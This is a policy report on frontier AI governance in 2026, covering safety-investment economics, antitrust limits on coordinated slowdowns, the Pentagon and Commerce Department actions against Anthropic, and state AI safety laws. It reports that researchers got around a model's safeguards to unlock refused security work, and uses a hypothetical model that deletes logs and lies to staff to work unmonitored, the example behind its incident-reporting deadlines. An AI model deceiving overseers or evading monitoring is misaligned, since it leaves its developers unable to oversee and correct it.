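In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more encouraging result about competition, but the competing firms are a developer's business customers. One developer supplies an AI model to at least two of them. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, and then each customer bargains with it over a fee. The customers then decide how much to spend on making the AI model safer for their own purposes, and finally compete for sales.

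Accidents cost the customers money through lost reputation or fines. Each customer's cost of producing one unit is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ is the extra cost due to imperfect safety training, $n$ is the effective amount of safety data and $\beta$ describes how quickly more data helps. The more data a customer already has, the less it gains from adding some.

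Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If one agency fixes its chatbot, its costs fall and it can take business from the others. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but part of that gain is the other agencies' loss. Competing agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The AI developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

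This is compatible with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result because the competition is at a different point in the supply chain. Travel agencies compete to sell holidays, and an agency that prevents an accident keeps the savings, whereas AI developers compete to reach AGI first and would share the benefit of preventing a catastrophe with all their rivals. Tsoy's main model has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether rivalry between developers makes them more careful. Business customers might push OpenAI to fix a chatbot that misleads travellers without giving it any reason to delay a model that could help someone build a weapon.

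### Rivalry with China

Even if every American developer agreed to slow down, Chinese ones might not. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead over China and use some of it for safety. According to InfoCom, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Thezvi supports these measures but thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, in which case developers could slow down more than he proposes.

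*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for a race between countries, arguing that racing makes catastrophes more likely, including nuclear ones, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the loser. If so, international cooperation would be the better choice even for a selfish country. This argument is most convincing if each side can check what the other is doing, which the July letter's signatories also wanted help with.

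A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal it. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be taking the trained parameters of American models. If he is right, Anthropic could protect more of its lead by spending a six-week delay on security than it would lose by waiting.

Amodei's export controls are in some tension with his third step, because China is unlikely to welcome both. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But Wiblin argues that stricter controls would strengthen the United States' position if it ever sought a treaty. Both points could be true, since pressure can make a government more willing to bargain and less willing to trust the other side.

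### When an agreement to delay would be unlawful

Critics suspect that a joint slowdown would mainly help the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. *The American Conservative* called the plan a cartel. Competition law is based on a similar suspicion of agreements between competitors.

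Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. These include price-fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could treat a promise to slow down together as a restriction of output.

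If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would release a new model before June, that would look a lot like a bare restriction, whatever their reasons. If they instead developed a shared test for dangerous abilities and each decided for itself what to do with the result, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. An agreement not to release any model that fails the test would fall somewhere in between. Section 1 doesn't apply if a company independently decides to delay a model, as Anthropic says it has done.

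Safety is a weak antitrust defence for an agreement that only restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a market where more competition is more dangerous, but under this precedent a court probably couldn't accept that danger as a defence.

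In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. Its list of examples includes agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on training runs would fit that description closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, while AI developers would be holding back one that might cause it. But the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about technical development even if it doesn't fix prices.

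Article 101 also allows an exemption if an agreement brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A shared safety test could plausibly meet these conditions, but a delay that included every leading developer would be less likely to meet the last condition.

### Exemptions, guidance and other countries' law

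The American government offers companies partial protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages if the companies notify the authorities. It generally doesn't cover promises to restrict the members' other research, which a slowdown would require. A company can also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The European Commission has guidelines on joint research, standards and exchanges of information, and can give informal guidance on new questions.

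Rivals may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, because American antitrust law protects petitions to the government. The July letter was therefore safer than a private agreement with the same aim. But encouragement from officials isn't enough to protect an agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The state lawmakers' call for coordination wouldn't protect developers from federal antitrust law either. Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote that mentions government mediation and antitrust waivers.

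Permission from one authority doesn't protect an agreement everywhere. A Justice Department letter describes only that department's intentions, so state attorneys general and private parties could still sue. Congress could block those lawsuits by passing an exemption, but it couldn't exempt anyone from Article 101, which applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect competition in the EU. The United States also applies its antitrust law to foreign companies. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let antitrust claims proceed against London insurers because British law allowed their conduct but didn't require it. Two developers in San Francisco that agreed to delay a model worldwide would need to consider European and British law as well as American law.

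### Sharing safety information

Developers can exchange many safety findings without agreeing to restrict anything. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a new way to get around a model's safeguards, both can fix the problem and still compete. The legal risk is higher if they exchange release dates, prices or plans for computing power, because rivals can use these to coordinate without an explicit promise. American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but European authorities can treat a private exchange of future plans as a restriction by object.

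In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks that direct sharing between developers risks breaking antitrust law and proposes a government or private body as an intermediary. Embedded evaluators could partly fill this role. An evaluator working at two companies could warn each that a standard test misses deceptive behaviour, but should not tell one privately that the other's next model is running late. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They weren't writing about AI, but the same reasoning should cover many findings about dangerous AI behaviour.

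### Is the antitrust risk overstated?

There is a good case that people overstate the antitrust risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access without needing an agreement to limit output, and any developer can delay its own model. Companies also benefit from blaming the law when they don't want to make a sacrifice. Authorities can also decide not to challenge agreements that serve the public. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, but it closed the investigation within months without taking action.

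That investigation also shows that a government hostile to a safety measure can use antitrust law against it, and Trump opposes slowing down. Even if the Justice Department did nothing, customers could sue for three times their losses. The antitrust risk seems overstated for shared tests, research and most safety information, but real for fixed delays and caps on computing power, which would slow development the most.

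## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, both times over restrictions on its models. In March, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude for two purposes. In June, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreigners access to its two newest models because officials thought people could get around the models' safeguards.

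### The two uses Anthropic refused

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Google, OpenAI and xAI held prototype contracts too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

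In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to a court filing cited in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It still refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic said Claude could not yet be used safely for either.

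The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records on millions of Americans from data brokers and uses a model to build a profile of each person. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this, but Anthropic's terms would not. The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that governments will insist on this more firmly as they come to depend on the models.

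Anthropic's rivals accepted weaker limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's deal covers both but gives the company no veto. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The terms it published allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would have applied even where neither required human control. OpenAI later added wording against domestic surveillance.

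### What the designation does to contractors

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that all federal agencies must permanently stop using Anthropic's products and that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

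On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The formal prohibition is narrower than the February ban. For example, if an aircraft manufacturer has 100 programmers working on a fighter jet and 300 on airliners, the formal prohibition requires only the first 100 to stop using Claude. Under the February ban, the company couldn't have bought Claude for any of the 400. It may still drop Claude everywhere under the formal prohibition, because it must also look for indirect uses, such as another supplier's software that sends requests to Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to check for both direct and indirect uses and to be careful about what they certify.

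Any customer can stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic could easily have survived losing the Pentagon's $200 million contract, which was worth about one day's revenue at the rate the company had reached by the third quarter of 2026. But a designation makes other customers stop buying too. The Pentagon was therefore imposing both a market constraint and a legal one, and Anthropic went to court only over the legal one. When Lin ruled for the company in August, she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports.

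### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco (10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the wider ban) | Washington (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin blocks the designation temporarily | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
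| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic and blocks the designation permanently | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

In April the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes them calling the harm "relatively contained", since it was financial and fell on one company.

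The final rulings differ largely because the statutes do. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier which openly enforces the limits in its contract isn't sabotaging or subverting a system. The Associated Press (2026) reported that she also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and punished it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. She called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim".

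Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. The two judges also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

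Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law treats a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Her reading seems more natural for a list that begins with sabotage, though the majority can reasonably reply that Congress wrote "any person" into this statute rather than "adversary".

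The majority's reading of the law could apply to many safety choices, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a pathogen. The Pentagon would still have to find that a particular refusal endangered national security, but the majority was willing to defer to the Pentagon on that question. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the law now presumptively covers every government contractor.

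Anthropic's victory in San Francisco doesn't help contractors much while the other designation is in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. However, the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the government argues the case raises no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. No decision on the rehearing request had been reported by the start of December.

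### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either version.

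Until then, American export controls on AI had dealt mainly with chips. Officials usually control a product by adding it to a published list that applies to every exporter. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

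The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers. They had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do security work that it should have refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same work. Anthropic had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it says the technique unlocked only requests within that margin. The government published no technical evidence, so outsiders can't check whether the weakness was as minor as Anthropic claims.

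### Why everyone lost access

The rule applied inside the United States because of a doctrine called *deemed export*. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as sending it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but people on temporary work visas are not. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence for the company's models.

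A company can usually obey a rule about territory by *geoblocking*, which means switching off a product or feature for users in particular places. It estimates each user's location from their internet connection. But the connection doesn't reveal the user's nationality. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes wording that required a licence both for exports to "any destination worldwide" and for access by any foreign person anywhere. The letter therefore combined a territorial rule with one based on nationality:

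| User | Territorial rule alone | Nationality rule alone | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in New York | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| American in Paris | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| French user in Paris | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Anthropic could have blocked the two users in Paris by location. But it had no reliable way to tell the engineer in San Francisco from the American in New York, and the order took effect immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Asking users for their nationality wouldn't have solved the problem. If 200 million people had answered and 1% had answered incorrectly, Anthropic would have misclassified two million users, and each foreigner it let through could have counted as a violation.

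Business customers would have had the same difficulty with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a nationality rule can also cover indirect use. A Texas bank might never give its Brazilian analyst an Anthropic account, but her spreadsheet software could still send requests to Fable 5 automatically. To comply, the bank would need to know who was behind each request and which model answered it.

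### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Bloomberg Law's reporters found the order legally new, as does Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which argues that the order probably exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which normally means that a foreign person receives or learns something like source code. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) or the code that runs it.

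The department itself had taken a similar view of cloud services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which it would hardly need to do if the department already had that power.

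The department's best answer is that access makes distillation possible, which might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

The two provisions Lutnick cited also raised problems. One concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to every foreigner. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as this law requires.

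The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. Whether it could legally apply to customers may remain unsettled. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

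### The security case

The government had a serious reason to control access. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so anyone who could remove its safeguards would have much the same abilities. A foreign intelligence service could use them to attack hospitals or power grids. Mayer Brown, though sceptical about the law, accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis for worrying about this. A letter to one company is also much faster than a new regulation, which matters if an attack could begin within days.

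Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. A foreign spy could have lied about their nationality or worked through an American company. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the spy could have used one of those instead.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. It did not object in general to the government blocking unsafe models, but wanted this done under a statute and through a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position, but Mayer Brown suggests a similar improvement, in which the department would publish technical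 thresholds that apply to every developer.

### How the government withdrew the order

Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 first. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to access the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 didn't change. The list made the rule much easier to follow, because Anthropic only had to know a user's organisation, not their nationality.

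On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again. It had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stops more harmless programming requests. The company made four broader commitments:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
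- It will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

None of these commitments stops foreigners from using the models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the main obstacle to lifting the order was officials' worry that people could get around the safeguards. The nationality rule therefore looks more like the available legal tool than the purpose of the order. It let the government stop the release until Anthropic had improved the safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

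### Customers in allied countries

The order made no exception for allies. A Canadian law firm and a Russian one both needed a licence, although only Russia was among the countries in the military-intelligence rule. American organisations already had access to Mythos 5, but after 30 June Anthropic was still asking the government to let it give access to its foreign partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. If those partners were running software with the same flaws, the delay made it harder for them to find and fix those flaws.

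The order may also have made testing harder. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Its non-American staff would have needed an American licence to examine the model again after 12 June, when officials most wanted to know how well the safeguards worked.

Customers abroad now know that the US government can withdraw an American model overnight. They can reduce that risk by using an *open-weight model*, whose weights are published so that others can run and change it without the developer. *The Cairo Review* expects discretionary controls of this kind to make such models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones. That would be a problem for American security policy, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after someone finds a way around its safeguards.

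### GPT-5.6 and government requests

The order also affected OpenAI, although the company received no letter of its own. On 26 June, Altman said the government had asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, first as a preview for selected partners approved by the administration. OpenAI agreed, but presented this as a short-term step. It said it expected to release the model more widely within weeks and that such government reviews were not sustainable.

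Officially, developers didn't need permission to release a model. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June had rejected licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models before release. OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But two weeks before it agreed, the government had stopped Anthropic from offering its two newest models to anyone, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

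An informal request can be even harder to challenge than a letter. Legion LegalTech could point to an order and the laws behind it, whereas a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June could see only that OpenAI had chosen to limit its release.

### One restriction punished and another required

In March the government penalised Anthropic for training Claude to refuse certain tasks. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter to make Fable 5 refuse more tasks, partly to satisfy the same government. The government's two positions are compatible if it wanted officials to decide who may use a model and for what. Officials wanted fewer limits on the military and stricter ones on everyone else. The consequences of a safety choice for a developer therefore depend heavily on whom it restricts, as well as on how dangerous the use is.

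Anthropic's home country partly explains these actions. Export controls apply mainly to American technology, so Lutnick couldn't have used the same letter to switch off a Chinese developer's model running in China. The Pentagon's designation depended much less on nationality. Section 4713 covers "any person", so the Pentagon could also have designated a French company that sold it AI on Anthropic's terms.

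Anthropic's nationality alone would not have predicted either action. American executives usually score high on managerial discretion, but here the US government imposed the constraints. Four American developers had Pentagon contracts, and only Anthropic, the one that insisted on its own limits, received a designation. The export laws had been in place for years before anyone used them to control access to a model. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the published control list.

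## Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

No federal law requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or report dangerous incidents. Three states have passed laws that do: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has no comparable law. The duties therefore come from the states where developers work and sell.

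### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to *frontier models*, general-purpose models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Alphabet's sales would make DeepMind a large developer even if DeepMind sold nothing.

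A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, judges its safeguards before releasing a model or using it heavily in-house, and protects the model's weights;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months;
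- report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

The framework must address *catastrophic risk*, which is a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

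Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for ignoring them. The law sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. If a company's framework promises that two outside teams will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the company breaks the law by releasing a model that only one team has tested. But if it first rewrites the framework to require one team, it can release the model lawfully, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made to its promise to pause.

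The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than eight minutes. A developer that lied about its framework would probably lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. SB 53 is therefore most useful against a developer that stops doing what its competitors already do.

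### What New York and Illinois add

New York first passed a stricter law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, cut these maximum penalties by 90% and copied most of SB 53's definitions. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

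Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
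| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

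The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

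Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) doubt that anyone is ready to carry out these audits, because the statute describes a profession that does not yet exist. California's two 2026 laws on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, might eventually help. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors.

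### One incident and three reports

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco offers its model in all three states and uses it internally to write code. On the morning of Monday 8 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. By noon on Wednesday, investigators have established that the model deleted records and gave staff false explanations so that it could work unmonitored. Nobody was running a test designed to provoke this, and the investigators think the model could have launched a major cyberattack while unmonitored.

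All three laws would treat this as a *critical safety incident*, because the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The company then has these deadlines:

- *Noon on Saturday 13 March*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York's report goes to the new office, and Illinois's goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
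- *Thursday 25 March*. California allows 15 days from discovery. A cautious company would count from Monday's gaps in the logs and report by 23 March.

If staff learn that the model has broken into a hospital's network and patients could die, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The company could send much the same short description to all three states, which all exempt the description from public-records requests. None of the laws requires the company to switch the model off, though the company's own framework might. If the model had deleted a customer's $10 million database by mistake, without deceiving anyone or creating a wider danger, the company wouldn't have had to report anything.

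### How a state reaches a company based elsewhere

Incorporating in Delaware doesn't exempt a company from other states' rules on what it sells. The New York and Illinois laws cover models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A large French developer with no American office would therefore have to register in New York before offering a frontier model to customers there.

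SB 53 contains no such limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 may therefore be an *extraterritorial rule*, one that applies to companies or conduct outside the jurisdiction that made it.

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge. A state can usually set conditions on products sold within its borders, even if producers elsewhere have to change their methods.

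This precedent supports all three laws when a developer offers its model to the state's residents. California would have a weaker case if it applied SB 53 to a model that a Texas company trained in Texas and never made available to Californians. A developer could also argue that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit, but this would be hard to prove while the laws' main duties are to publish documents and report emergencies.

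Most developers will probably adopt one policy for the whole country. They run the same model in every state, and people in any state can read a framework published online. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Geoblocking Illinois would avoid the audit but would mean losing users in a state of more than 12 million people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard.

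A company can use a single policy for all three states only while their laws are compatible. If the deadlines differ, it can meet the strictest one, but it couldn't comply with both laws if one state required it to publish a document and another required it to keep that document secret.

### Federal attempts to override the states

*Preemption* is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the authority. The president can't preempt them by executive order alone.

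In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the commission can override these laws.

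The administration has had more success pressuring states than preempting their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, similar to SB 53, that passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader to oppose it. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, the state replaced a broader AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled.

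Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of all three state laws.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preempt only state rules weaker than the federal ones. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were five days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would survive and California's 15-day rule would not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but on their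 own they would be 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a presidential veto. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempted any of the three laws.

### One national rule, or none

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also cites CCIA's estimate that if federal law overrode the states' AI laws, the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

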